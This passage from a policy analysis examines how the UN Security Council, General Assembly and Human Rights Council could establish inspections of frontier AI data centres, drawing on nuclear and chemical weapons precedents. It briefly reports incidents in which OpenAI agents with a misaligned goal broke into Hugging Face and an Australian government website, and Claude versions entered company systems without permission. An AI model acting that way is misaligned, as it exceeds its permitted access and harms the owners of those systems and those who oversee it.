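The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting on decisions about peaceful settlement, but this offers only a limited way round the veto. Australia, for example, could bring its complaint about the OpenAI agent to the Council as a dispute with the United States. The Council could then investigate under Article 34, and the United States would in principle have to abstain because that article is in Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement.

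The duty of parties to a dispute to abstain from voting would probably not get inspectors into an American data centre. It does not apply under Chapter VII, which gives the Council its firmest power to compel a state. Permanent members also seldom concede that they are parties to a dispute. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft resolution, supported by eleven members, that deplored its invasion of Ukraine.

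### How much of frontier AI lies elsewhere

Reuters describes the United States and China as the two dominant countries in AI development. The computer scientist Yejin Choi told the Council in September 2025 that a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

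Those companies depend on equipment made elsewhere. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. South Korean companies make much of the memory used with those chips. American companies also use large data centres in countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates.

Neither the Netherlands nor South Korea has a permanent seat on the Council. The Council could legally order them to report every shipment and admit inspectors to their factories, which would help an inspectorate follow chips to their destination. But a permanent member can veto a resolution about any country, as Russia did to protect Syria. The United States would have at least as strong a motive to protect a foreign data centre that held an American company's models.

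Taiwan would be especially difficult to cover. It is not a UN member, so it has not accepted the Charter's duty to obey the Council, and China claims it as Chinese territory. China would almost certainly veto a resolution that treated Taiwan as a state. The IAEA has worked around this problem and applies safeguards to nuclear material in Taiwan, even though Taiwan is not a member of the agency.

Frontier AI may also spread to other regions. French President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that every region should develop its own computing power and large language models, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). If other regions caught up, the Council could lawfully impose inspections on more of the industry. For now, it could impose them only on countries that have frontier chips and no permanent member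 protecting them, and there are probably few such countries.

### When permanent members have accepted inspection

Almost by definition, a state with a veto will not be inspected against its will. But the permanent members have sometimes agreed to binding rules or inspections. All five voted for Resolution 1540, which binds them like every other state, although it does not provide for inspections. All five admit OPCW inspectors to their chemical plants. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors live beside their missile factories.

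The five have also opened some of their nuclear sites to the IAEA, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards only from members without nuclear weapons. During the negotiations in the 1960s, industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan objected that inspections would burden their nuclear companies and might expose commercial secrets, while American and Soviet competitors would face neither problem. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson responded by offering to place American nuclear sites under safeguards, except those with direct significance for national security. The United Kingdom made a similar offer. Safeguards agreements took effect for the United Kingdom in 1978, the United States in 1980, France in 1981, the Soviet Union in 1985 and China in 1989.

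Under these voluntary agreements, the state decides which sites or materials to offer and can later withdraw them. The IAEA chooses which of the offered sites or materials to inspect. It usually inspects only a few sites, partly because it learns little by confirming that civilian material has stayed out of weapons in a country that is allowed to make them.

China and the United States could make a similar offer for AI, each listing its commercial data centres and leaving out military ones. That might reassure other countries that inspections would not put their companies at a disadvantage. But it would be a poor way to find a forbidden training run, because the developer could use an unlisted data centre. The more a government valued frontier AI for its own security, the more data centres it would want to leave out.

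These examples show that permanent members will accept inspectors, but on terms they have negotiated. A Council resolution could include negotiated terms too. A formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting in the United States, but a willing president can instruct the ambassador to vote for a resolution without asking the Senate.

If the Council created an inspectorate with no end date, a permanent member that had voted for it could not later withdraw, and any of the other four could veto a resolution to close it. One sympathetic government could therefore bind its successors. Supporters of lasting oversight might welcome this, but a cautious government might refuse to vote for the resolution because of it. A later government of that member could also turn the inspectors away and veto any penalty.

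### What the permanent members have said about AI

The United Kingdom called the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. The United States called the second, in December 2024, according to Security Council Report. By the next high-level debate, in September 2025, the United States firmly opposed international control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports. At the same debate, China's vice foreign minister said that countries urgently needed a consensus on governing AI globally, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025).

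On 31 December 2025, four of the Security Council's fifteen members issued a joint statement on AI and international security. Slovenia, which was about to leave the Council, drafted it with the support of Denmark, France and Greece. The four recalled the Council's primary responsibility for peace and promised to keep following AI's implications for that work, but took no position on how to govern the technology. Even so, France was the only permanent member to join. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, attributes the statement's caution to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in AI governance.

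France then used its presidency of the Council to call the meeting of 23 September 2026. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained the decision in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), citing the break-in at Hugging Face and separate incidents in which versions of Anthropic's Claude entered a company's systems without permission. He called the meeting the first step in an international regulatory effort that would take time but was irreversible.

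The five permanent members disagreed at the meeting about who should control AI. Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, summarize all five statements:

- **France** wanted states to write common rules within the UN, strengthen safeguards and set up a global mechanism for governing AI.
- **The United Kingdom** said governments must ensure that AI is safe and that AI companies are transparent, and that the benefits depend on having regulation in place.
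- **China** called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security.
- **Russia** said humans must keep control of AI, but that each state should decide on the controls for itself. It wanted any international dialogue to be between governments and to proceed by consensus.
- **The United States** said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause.

Kratsios also warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. The day before, President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States would accept no "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, Xinhua reported. These statements appear to rule out UN inspectors in American data centres.

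A Security Council resolution to create an AI inspectorate could well meet two vetoes, from the United States and Russia. Trump wants to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, 2026), and Russia's insistence on national controls would also rule out an imposed inspectorate. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* contrasts Trump's position with that of even the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, but the United States was less isolated in the Council than that suggests.

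China's position is the hardest to interpret. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and said that technology companies should submit to public regulation and oversight, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. This differs from the United States' position, but China risks little by supporting oversight in general while the United States is sure to block it. Public oversight of companies could also mean oversight by the Chinese government alone. An offer to admit foreign inspectors to a particular data centre would be a better test of China's support.

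The British and French governments have continued to press for cooperation. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that nations must urgently unite behind the principle that humans always retain control over AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Most governments could endorse that principle without admitting inspectors. France went further in September by calling for a global mechanism within the UN, but such a mechanism need not be a Council body or have a right of entry.

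Some elected members want the Council to do more. At the September meeting, Liberia's ambassador argued that any technology affecting war, sovereignty and geopolitical stability falls within the Council's responsibilities, and that the Council should not wait for a collapse before acting. But a single permanent member could veto a proposal even if all ten elected members supported it.

### What the Council could do without consensus

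The study of the Council and AI published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation concludes that the permanent members lack the consensus needed for a dedicated subsidiary body or even a new agenda item. It attributes the problem more to a lack of political will than to a lack of institutional tools, and recommends adapting what the Council already has. The Council could hold regular briefings on AI, consider AI risks when it discusses particular countries, and have its existing experts look for violations that involve the technology.

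The study is right about a subsidiary body with binding powers, but it is too pessimistic about getting AI onto the agenda. No permanent member can veto an agenda item, as the March 2026 vote on the Iran sanctions committee showed. Nine members could put frontier AI on the agenda over American objections and hear evidence from scientists and companies, though they could not compel anyone to supply it.

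The study also argues that repeated debates can slowly create customary law, rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. A customary rule might eventually form around a principle such as human control over the use of force. One requiring inspection is much less likely, because a state that consistently objects while a customary rule is forming is generally not bound by it. American officials rejected global governance of AI in both 2025 and 2026, and a state needs a record of such objections to claim this exemption.

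### The US–China incident channel

Three days after the Council's September meeting, China and the United States announced their own agreement. Following a summit in Washington, they said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, and agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. China's one-page statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

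The channel is the best available evidence of what the two governments will accept. It is a bilateral arrangement for communication, with no announced role for inspectors or the UN. Agreement may have been easier because both governments would want to know quickly whether an intrusion came from a malfunctioning AI agent or a deliberate attack. Company and scientific speakers had asked the Council for shared incident reporting that same week, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

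A channel of this kind can lead to inspection, but it may take a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their crisis hotline in 1963 and did not agree to inspect each other's missile sites until 1987. Incident reports could give China and the United States a reason to move faster. If one government doubted the other's account of an incident, it might ask to see the computer logs, and the two would then have to discuss how to check them.

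### Whether a treaty does better

A treaty cannot compel China or the United States either. Both would have to sign and ratify it, and a government that would veto a Council inspectorate would probably also refuse to join a treaty with the same powers.

But a refusal would damage a treaty less, because the other members could still create an agency. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea joined, the agency could track chipmaking equipment and memory even without the United States. It would have no access to American territory, however, which would be a very large gap.

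A treaty also gives the two rivals more ways to protect themselves from each other. It could take effect only once both had ratified it, so neither would have to open its data centres first. It could also require equal numbers of inspections and let either side leave if the other cheated. But requiring both to ratify gives each something close to a veto over the whole agreement. The test-ban treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, and it is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature.

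If China and the United States did join, the agency could inspect them routinely without the Council's approval. If it found a serious violation by either, that state could veto any punishment by the Council. The agency's other members would have to respond themselves, perhaps by cutting off the state's supply of chips or equipment.

The Council might be more useful after China and the United States, the two leading AI states, had agreed on inspections for themselves than before. It played such a role in Syria, where it made binding a plan for the country's chemical weapons that Russia and the United States had already agreed on. China and the United States could ask the Council to extend similar duties to countries that had not joined their agreement. France, Russia or the United Kingdom could still veto that extension, but not the agreement itself.

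## Bodies that no state can veto: the General Assembly and the Human Rights Council

China and the United States can each veto an AI inspectorate in the Security Council, but neither has a veto in the General Assembly or the Human Rights Council. However, inspectors sent by either of those two bodies can enter only the countries that invite them. Both bodies have still investigated hostile governments, mostly from outside those governments' territory.

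### What the Assembly may do when the Council is blocked

In June 1950 the Security Council could call for military help for South Korea only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. The Soviet Union returned in August and began using its veto. On 3 November the Assembly responded by adopting the Uniting for Peace resolution, with 52 votes in favour, 5 against and 2 abstentions.

Under the Uniting for Peace resolution, if a veto keeps the Council from dealing with an apparent threat to the peace, the Assembly can take up the matter and recommend collective measures. It can recommend armed force only after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. If the Assembly is not in session, any nine Council members can call an emergency session. The veto does not apply to this procedural vote, so Russia could not block the emergency session on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

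The Assembly can recommend strong measures. In May 1951 it asked all states to stop sending arms, oil and other strategic goods to China and North Korea. It could ask states to stop selling advanced chips to a country that refused AI inspections. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be free to ignore the request, but it might make an embargo easier for them to defend.

Inspection is harder because it needs the host government's consent. Uniting for Peace also created a Peace Observation Commission of fourteen states, including all five permanent members, to report on areas of international tension. The commission could enter a country only "upon the invitation or with the consent" of its government, and the Assembly hardly used it.

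The UN force that the Assembly sent to Egypt during the Suez crisis of 1956 had the same limitation. Egypt agreed to admit the force, but Israel refused to have it on its side of the border. When Egypt withdrew its consent in May 1967, the force left, and war broke out within weeks. A government could likewise end an Assembly inspection of its data centres by withdrawing consent.

The Soviet Union refused to pay for the force in Egypt, and France joined it in refusing to pay for a later force in the Congo. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) whether the costs were expenses of the UN, which all members must share. In its *Certain Expenses* opinion of 1962, the court said by nine votes to five that they were. It reasoned that the Charter gives the Council primary but not exclusive responsibility for peace. Only the Council can order coercive action, but the Assembly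 can organize operations with the consent of the states concerned.

On this reasoning, the Assembly could lawfully run voluntary inspections of data centres and charge every UN member for them, including those that had voted against them. It could probably continue this work even if the Security Council took up the same subject. The Charter restricts the Assembly's recommendations on matters the Security Council is handling, but in 2004 the ICJ accepted that the two bodies had come to deal with the same matters in parallel.

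These are the main investigative bodies that the Assembly and the Human Rights Council have created without the Security Council's approval, along with the Assembly's panel on AI:

| Body | Created by | Vote | Entry to the country concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General's mechanism for chemical and biological weapons | Assembly, 1987 | No vote | By consent; Syria gave it in 2013 |
| Inquiry on Syria | Human Rights Council, August 2011 | 33 to 4, with 9 abstentions | Almost none until December 2024 |
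| Inquiry on North Korea | Human Rights Council, March 2013 | No vote | Refused |
| Syria evidence mechanism | Assembly, December 2016 | 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions | None until December 2024 |
| Myanmar evidence mechanism | Human Rights Council, September 2018 | 35 to 3, with 7 abstentions | Refused |
| Scientific panel on AI | Assembly, August 2025 | No vote | No inspection powers |

### Collecting evidence for later trials

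After Russia and China blocked the Security Council from referring Syria to the International Criminal Court (ICC), Liechtenstein led an effort to have the General Assembly act instead. The Assembly could not create a court with power over Syrians, so in December 2016 it created the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism to prepare cases for courts that already had jurisdiction. The Mechanism collects and preserves evidence of serious crimes in Syria since 2011 and builds files for prosecutors. It cannot charge anyone or order anyone to hand over documents.

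Russia told the Secretary-General in February 2017 that the mechanism was unlawful. It argued that the Assembly had no prosecutorial powers to give, that the Security Council was already dealing with Syria, and that Syria had not consented.

No court has ruled on these objections, but they are fairly weak. The mechanism does not prosecute anyone, and the UN staff tribunal was a precedent for the Assembly creating a body with powers the Assembly itself lacks. Syria's consent would matter if the mechanism claimed a right to enter the country, but it only receives what people and governments choose to provide. The same arguments would support an Assembly body that gathered voluntarily provided evidence about AI development, but not one that demanded entry to a data centre.

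The mechanism began work outside Syria, using material from refugees, Syrian organizations, governments and other UN investigators. Prosecutors in more than a dozen countries have asked for its help. Its head was able to visit Damascus only after the government fell in December 2024.

In September 2018 the Human Rights Council set up a similar mechanism for Myanmar, whose army had driven hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. China was one of three members to vote against it. Myanmar has never admitted the investigators, but they have given evidence to the ICC and for a genocide case at the ICJ. In November 2024 the ICC's prosecutor thanked the mechanism when he requested an arrest warrant for Myanmar's military leader.

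The Myanmar investigators also needed data from Facebook, which people had used to spread hatred of the Rohingya. In August 2020 the mechanism's head complained that the company had not shared the evidence he wanted, and Facebook handed over a first set of data later that month. Public criticism may have helped, but the mechanism had no legal power to make Facebook cooperate. An Assembly body investigating a frontier developer would also lack that power, and the developer might have more to lose by cooperating than Facebook did.

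### How inquiries work without entering a country

The General Assembly elects the Human Rights Council's 47 members, who can order an inquiry by simple majority. In 2013 the Council set up an inquiry on North Korea. The country never let the investigators in, so they held public hearings in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington, where more than 80 witnesses and experts testified. They also interviewed about 240 people in private and studied satellite images of prison camps. In February 2014 they concluded that North Korea had committed crimes against humanity.

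North Korea dismissed the findings, but the investigation helped put human rights in North Korea on the Security Council's agenda in December 2014. The vote was 11 to 2, and China and Russia could not veto the decision because it was procedural. The Council did not follow the inquiry's recommendation to refer the case to the ICC.

An AI inquiry could copy some of these methods, using satellite images, trade records and the accounts of former employees, but the results would probably be less conclusive. Thousands of North Koreans had escaped and could describe what had happened to them, while only a few engineers may know what a particular cluster of chips is computing. Investigators could not tell from a satellite image whether a data center was running forbidden training or ordinary commercial work. Even if the inquiry kept witnesses' identities secret, it could not protect an employee from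 prosecution at home for revealing trade secrets.

A powerful state can also avoid investigation by the Human Rights Council, even though no member has a veto. Saudi Arabia opposed an inquiry into the war in Yemen, and in October 2021 the council's members voted 21 to 18, with 7 abstentions, against renewing it. A year later they voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating a UN report on abuses in China's Xinjiang region. Winning such a vote takes more support than vetoing a resolution, but a major economic power can often get it.

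### The Secretary-General's mechanism

The Secretary-General's mechanism is the closest thing the Assembly has to a weapons inspectorate. Any UN member can report a suspected use of chemical or biological weapons, and the Secretary-General can open an investigation without asking the Security Council. The Assembly requested this procedure in 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, and the Council endorsed the idea the following year. The mechanism has no permanent inspectors and relies on experts and laboratories that governments nominate in advance.

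In an earlier Assembly investigation, in 1981 and 1982, UN experts examined American claims that Soviet-backed forces were using toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. None of the three countries let the experts in, and the investigation's findings were inconclusive.

Syria itself asked for an investigation in March 2013, after an attack on the town of Khan al-Assal that it blamed on rebels. Britain and France wanted the investigation to cover other attacks too, but Syria resisted. The investigators, led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström, did not reach Damascus until 18 August. Three days later, rockets carrying sarin hit suburbs a few kilometres away.

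Syria agreed on 25 August to let the inspectors visit the suburbs, and they went the next day. Snipers fired on their convoy, but the team interviewed survivors, took blood and soil samples, and measured the remains of the rockets. On 16 September it reported "clear and convincing evidence" that surface-to-surface rockets had delivered sarin. The team had no mandate to say who had fired them, but some governments used its measurements to argue that Syrian forces were responsible.

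This was a success, since Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and no treaty required it to admit inspectors. It was also partly luck, because the team was already in Damascus for another purpose. The threat of American air strikes may have helped as well.

A similar mechanism might work better for AI incidents than for routine inspection. After the OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website, for example, Australia could have invited UN experts to examine the website's server logs and publish an independent account. The experts would have needed cooperation from OpenAI, and probably from the American government, to examine the company's records. A roster of experts would also cost much less than a permanent staff.

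### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025 (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The resolution created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies and others that lasts up to two days (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025).

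The panel's task is to analyse existing research. Its reports must be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do, and it may not deal with military AI. The resolution gives the panel no right to enter a data centre, test a model or require information from a company. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, published by CSIS, a research institute in Washington, describes the agreement as a "minimum common denominator". The mandate probably had to be this narrow for states to reach consensus.

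Even so, the United States came to oppose the panel. The Secretary-General recommended 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. When the Assembly met to appoint them on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, with Ukraine objecting to the Russian nominee's links to a state-owned bank.

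The American vote would have defeated a substantive proposal in the Security Council, but it did not block the panel in the Assembly. Two of the panel's 40 members are American and two are Chinese, the most the resolution allows from one country, though all members serve in a personal capacity.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel (2026) cites estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. If those estimates are roughly right, an inspectorate that both countries refused to admit would have no access to about nine-tenths of that computing power. The panel also finds that most UN members depend on AI systems that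 they cannot build, inspect or audit.

On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The panel found that the agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let them do so. It warned that stopping this incident did not prove that people could control more capable agents. Its announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), adds that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. In November the panel published a brief on helping countries develop the skills and data they need to benefit from AI, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

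The September brief gave governments a common account of the incident two days before the Security Council discussed frontier AI. An expert body can do this without a right of entry, and its conclusions may carry more weight because its members come from rival countries. But the panel had no power to demand OpenAI's internal records, so it depended on what the companies and other researchers disclosed and could not independently check whether they had left anything out.

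The Global Dialogue has even less to do with inspection. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the Dialogue's first full meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a fund for AI and initiatives on training and environmental transparency. The Dialogue will next meet in New York in 2027. It gives states without frontier developers a place to discuss the rules, which few other AI forums do. CSIS considers it more a symbol of political will than a source of regulation, and doubts that it can achieve much soon without the United States.

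### How divided the Assembly is on AI

Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. This interest has produced large majorities for some proposals. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, and another on AI in nuclear command systems by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against both resolutions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) notes that the United States had supported a similar text on military AI only a year before. The resolutions encourage safeguards and further talks but do not create inspectors.

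A Russian draft on civilian AI and development won a much smaller majority. The Assembly's economic committee approved it in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss AI and, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik, says that AI should not become the privilege of a few states or companies. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

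The objections were mostly about procedure and control of the agenda. The European Union said the draft was an attempt to influence a review of UN digital policy before the talks had begun, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Canada, Australia and New Zealand also had mainly procedural concerns. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. Cuba, which supported the draft, said developing countries needed a meaningful role in setting the rules.

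That vote would not have been enough to create and pay for an AI inspectorate. The Charter requires a two-thirds majority for budget decisions and for recommendations on peace and security, and abstentions do not count. With 136 states voting yes or no, the sponsors would have needed 91 yes votes, twelve more than they got. An inspectorate could attract wider support if its sponsors included both Western and developing countries, as those of Resolution 79/325 did. But governments would have to accept much more than under the Russian draft, which included no inspections.

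### Launching a treaty from the Assembly

The Assembly can also help create an inspectorate by adopting the text of a treaty, as it did with the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996. Governments had negotiated that treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum where every member must agree, but India blocked the final text. Australia then took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions.

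The Assembly's vote bypassed India's objection to the text, but India can still block the treaty from taking effect, because it is one of the 44 states that must ratify first and it has never signed. The vote bound no state, and individual governments still had to be persuaded.

The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, avoided that problem. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in March 2013, but the Assembly adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. It needed only fifty ratifications, from any states, and took effect in December 2014. Russia has never joined, and the United States signed but did not ratify.

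An AI treaty could follow either model. If Guterres's November 2026 call for a global framework leads to negotiations and one government blocks consensus, the Assembly could still adopt the text by vote. The treaty's ratification rule would then determine whether China or the United States could delay its entry into force.

A vote in the Assembly would still be useful because most governments would have endorsed the treaty's text. Holdouts would have to explain why they would not sign it, and a future American or Chinese government could join without restarting negotiations.

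### Budget pressure in place of the veto

A state that cannot veto an Assembly body can try to block its funding. The Syria evidence mechanism began with voluntary contributions because its supporters did not want a budget dispute to delay it. In December 2019 the Assembly moved it and the Myanmar mechanism to the UN's regular budget for 2020. Russia proposed several amendments to prevent this and lost every vote.

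Refusing to pay is more effective than voting no. The United States is responsible for 22 per cent of the regular budget and China for about 20 per cent. According to the United Nations, a member loses its Assembly vote only when its arrears equal or exceed its contributions for the previous two full years. A large contributor can therefore withhold a great deal of money before it faces any penalty.

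Even that penalty is hard to enforce against a powerful state. The Soviet Union refused to pay for the peacekeeping forces after the ICJ's 1962 opinion, and by 1964 it owed enough to lose its vote. The Assembly went almost the whole of its next session without formal votes to avoid deciding whether the Soviet Union could take part. In August 1965 the United States stopped insisting on the penalty, and said it might also refuse to pay for UN activities it opposed.

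The United States paid none of its contribution to the UN's regular budget in 2025, which worsened a cash shortage across the organization. In February of that year, the Human Rights Council ordered an inquiry into abuses in eastern Congo, but months later the UN still lacked the money to start it. No state had vetoed the inquiry, and the American refusal to pay was not aimed at it.

An AI inspectorate would be especially exposed to this kind of pressure. The governments that objected to Russia's AI resolution, including the United States, Japan and the members of the European Union, pay more than half of the UN's regular budget. An inspectorate would also need secure computers and well-paid specialists, so it would cost far more than a panel of part-time experts.

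The AI panel gets support from existing UN staff and voluntary contributions. In its preliminary report, the panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy, and says it could not have done its work without them. This arrangement protects the panel from an American refusal to pay but makes it dependent on a few donors.

Resolution 79/325 also encourages companies to contribute, provided that the UN publishes the donations. Company donations may be acceptable for a panel that reviews research, but inspectors could hardly take money from the developers whose data centres they were checking. Supportive governments could instead pay several years' inspection costs into a fund in advance. No single government could then stop the inspections by withholding one year's payment, though any host could still stop them on its own territory by withdrawing its invitation.

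## How long each foundation takes to build

An inspectorate's founding speed is the time from the first serious proposal to the first inspection. It has three parts: proposal to adoption, adoption to legal force, and legal force to first inspection. A Security Council resolution can bind states from the day the Council adopts it, but a treaty binds nobody until enough governments have ratified it, often with their parliaments' approval.

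| | Proposal to adoption | Adoption to legal force | Legal force to first inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM | 5 weeks (end of the Gulf War, 28 February 1991, to 3 April 1991) | None | 67 days (9 June 1991) |
| Resolution 1540 | 7 months (23 September 2003 to 28 April 2004) | None | No inspectors |
| UNMOVIC | 1 year (16 December 1998 to 17 December 1999) | None | 2 years 11 months (27 November 2002) |
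| IAEA | 2 years 10 months (8 December 1953 to 23 October 1956) | 9 months (29 July 1957) | About 5 years (1962) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 24 years (1968 to 3 September 1992) | 4 years 8 months (29 April 1997) | About 1 month (June 1997) |
| Test-ban treaty | Under 3 years (1994 to 10 September 1996) | Not in force after 30 years | None |

The first interval is the least exact because it depends on when a proposal is considered to have begun. SIPRI's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) dates the chemical weapons negotiations from 1968, when a UN disarmament committee took up the subject, while UNODA counts only twelve years of talks. The five weeks for UNSCOM exclude the invasion and war that made Iraq accept it. Even with different starting dates, the Council would still have taken weeks or months to adopt a text, and treaty negotiators would have taken years.

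### Where the time went

The Council accepted the Secretary-General's plan for UNSCOM sixteen days after adopting Resolution 687, according to the United Nations. The commission could start quickly because it borrowed staff and equipment from governments. It later drew most of its cash from frozen Iraqi assets.

UNMOVIC had the same legal foundation but took far longer to reach Iraq. CBW Events records that in September 2001 UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, told the Council it was ready to carry out its mandate. The Council could make its order binding in a day, but it could not make Iraq comply, and the inspectors waited another fourteen months to be admitted.

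The IAEA was slow for a different reason. In 1957 it had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard", according to Fischer, a former senior official of the agency. In 1958 the United States agreed that EURATOM, a new nuclear organization of six Western European countries, could inspect its own members' use of American nuclear supplies, which took away most of the IAEA's likely work. Fischer argues in his history of the agency that the agreement also removed the Soviet Union's main reason to help build the IAEA's inspection system, which was to keep watch on West Germany. The Soviet Union instead sided with India and other critics of safeguards.

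The IAEA's Board did not approve its first inspection rules until January 1961, and they covered only smaller reactors. In June it set rules for inspectors' conduct, which required at least a week's notice of most visits. The first inspection, in 1962, checked the design of a small research reactor in Norway.

Governments negotiated for much longer before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, but inspectors started work about a month afterwards. The treaty already contained detailed inspection rules, and an organization had spent four years preparing for the work.

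### When the permanent members agree

The Council acted fastest when its permanent members wanted the same thing, as with Resolution 687, which all five voted for. Resolution 1540 took longer. President George W. Bush proposed it in September 2003, and the five negotiated among themselves for months before showing the elected members a draft in March 2004. They disagreed about sanctions for a year before creating UNMOVIC, and three of them abstained from the vote. So the Council can act without full agreement, provided every permanent member would rather let the resolution pass than veto it.

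Agreement among the major powers has also sped up treaties. The Soviet Union dismissed the American proposal for the IAEA in 1954 but joined the negotiations in July 1955. A group of twelve governments then completed the draft in eight weeks in early 1956, and a conference approved it that October. Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention needed sixteen years to agree on even the basic structure of a draft. SIPRI credits separate US-Soviet talks from 1986 to 1991 with giving the wider negotiations new momentum.

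Treaties among a few powers can be faster still. In July 1963 the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States took ten days to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and it was in force by 10 October. The ban left out underground tests, largely because the three countries could not agree on inspections. The American-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles included inspections, which began on 1 July 1988, less than seven months after the two leaders signed it. But the talks had begun in 1981, so most of the delay came before the two governments agreed, as with UNMOVIC.

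The 1996 test-ban treaty is the best evidence against relying on agreement alone. All five permanent members signed it the day it opened for signature, but three of them are now among the nine states whose ratification it still needs, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States and China never ratified it. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

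If the five permanent members had put the nuclear test ban into a Chapter VII resolution in September 1996, and four other Council members had supported it, it would have been binding immediately. The Council can act faster because it needs the permanent members to agree only once, whereas a treaty needs their agreement to last until their legislatures have voted. The criminal tribunals the Council created likewise had legal force immediately, while the treaty creating the International Criminal Court took four years to get enough ratifications.

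That advantage could matter for AI because governments change their positions quickly. The United States, for example, turned against the UN's scientific panel on AI within six months of letting the General Assembly create it. A treaty signed by one American president could easily reach the Senate under another. But a quick Council vote would not guarantee that a later government would cooperate either.

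### Starting work before the treaty takes effect

A preparatory commission is a temporary body of signatory states that sets up a treaty agency while governments are still ratifying the treaty. The one for chemical weapons first met on 8 February 1993, less than four weeks after the convention opened for signature. By the end of that year, only Fiji, Mauritius, the Seychelles and Sweden had ratified it, according to Stock in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. Without the commission, the agency would probably have had to start from nothing in 1997.

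The convention was to take effect 180 days after the sixty-fifth ratification, which came at the end of October 1996. The commission had planned its hiring around that date. Its authorized staff rose from 123 to 229 during the 180 days, and 148 trainee inspectors began their courses in January 1997 (OPCW Preparatory Commission, *Final Report*, 1997). The commission had already opened a laboratory. At their first conference in May, the members approved more than 70 decisions, most of which the commission had already taken, according to the Arms Control Association.

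The early start had limits. The commission decided everything by consensus, and after sixteen sessions it still handed over a list of unresolved questions, some about verification. OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998) records 125 inspections in 22 countries by the end of 1997, but the inspection teams never brought their own analytical equipment. Only 31 of the 87 states that owed declarations within the first month sent them on time.

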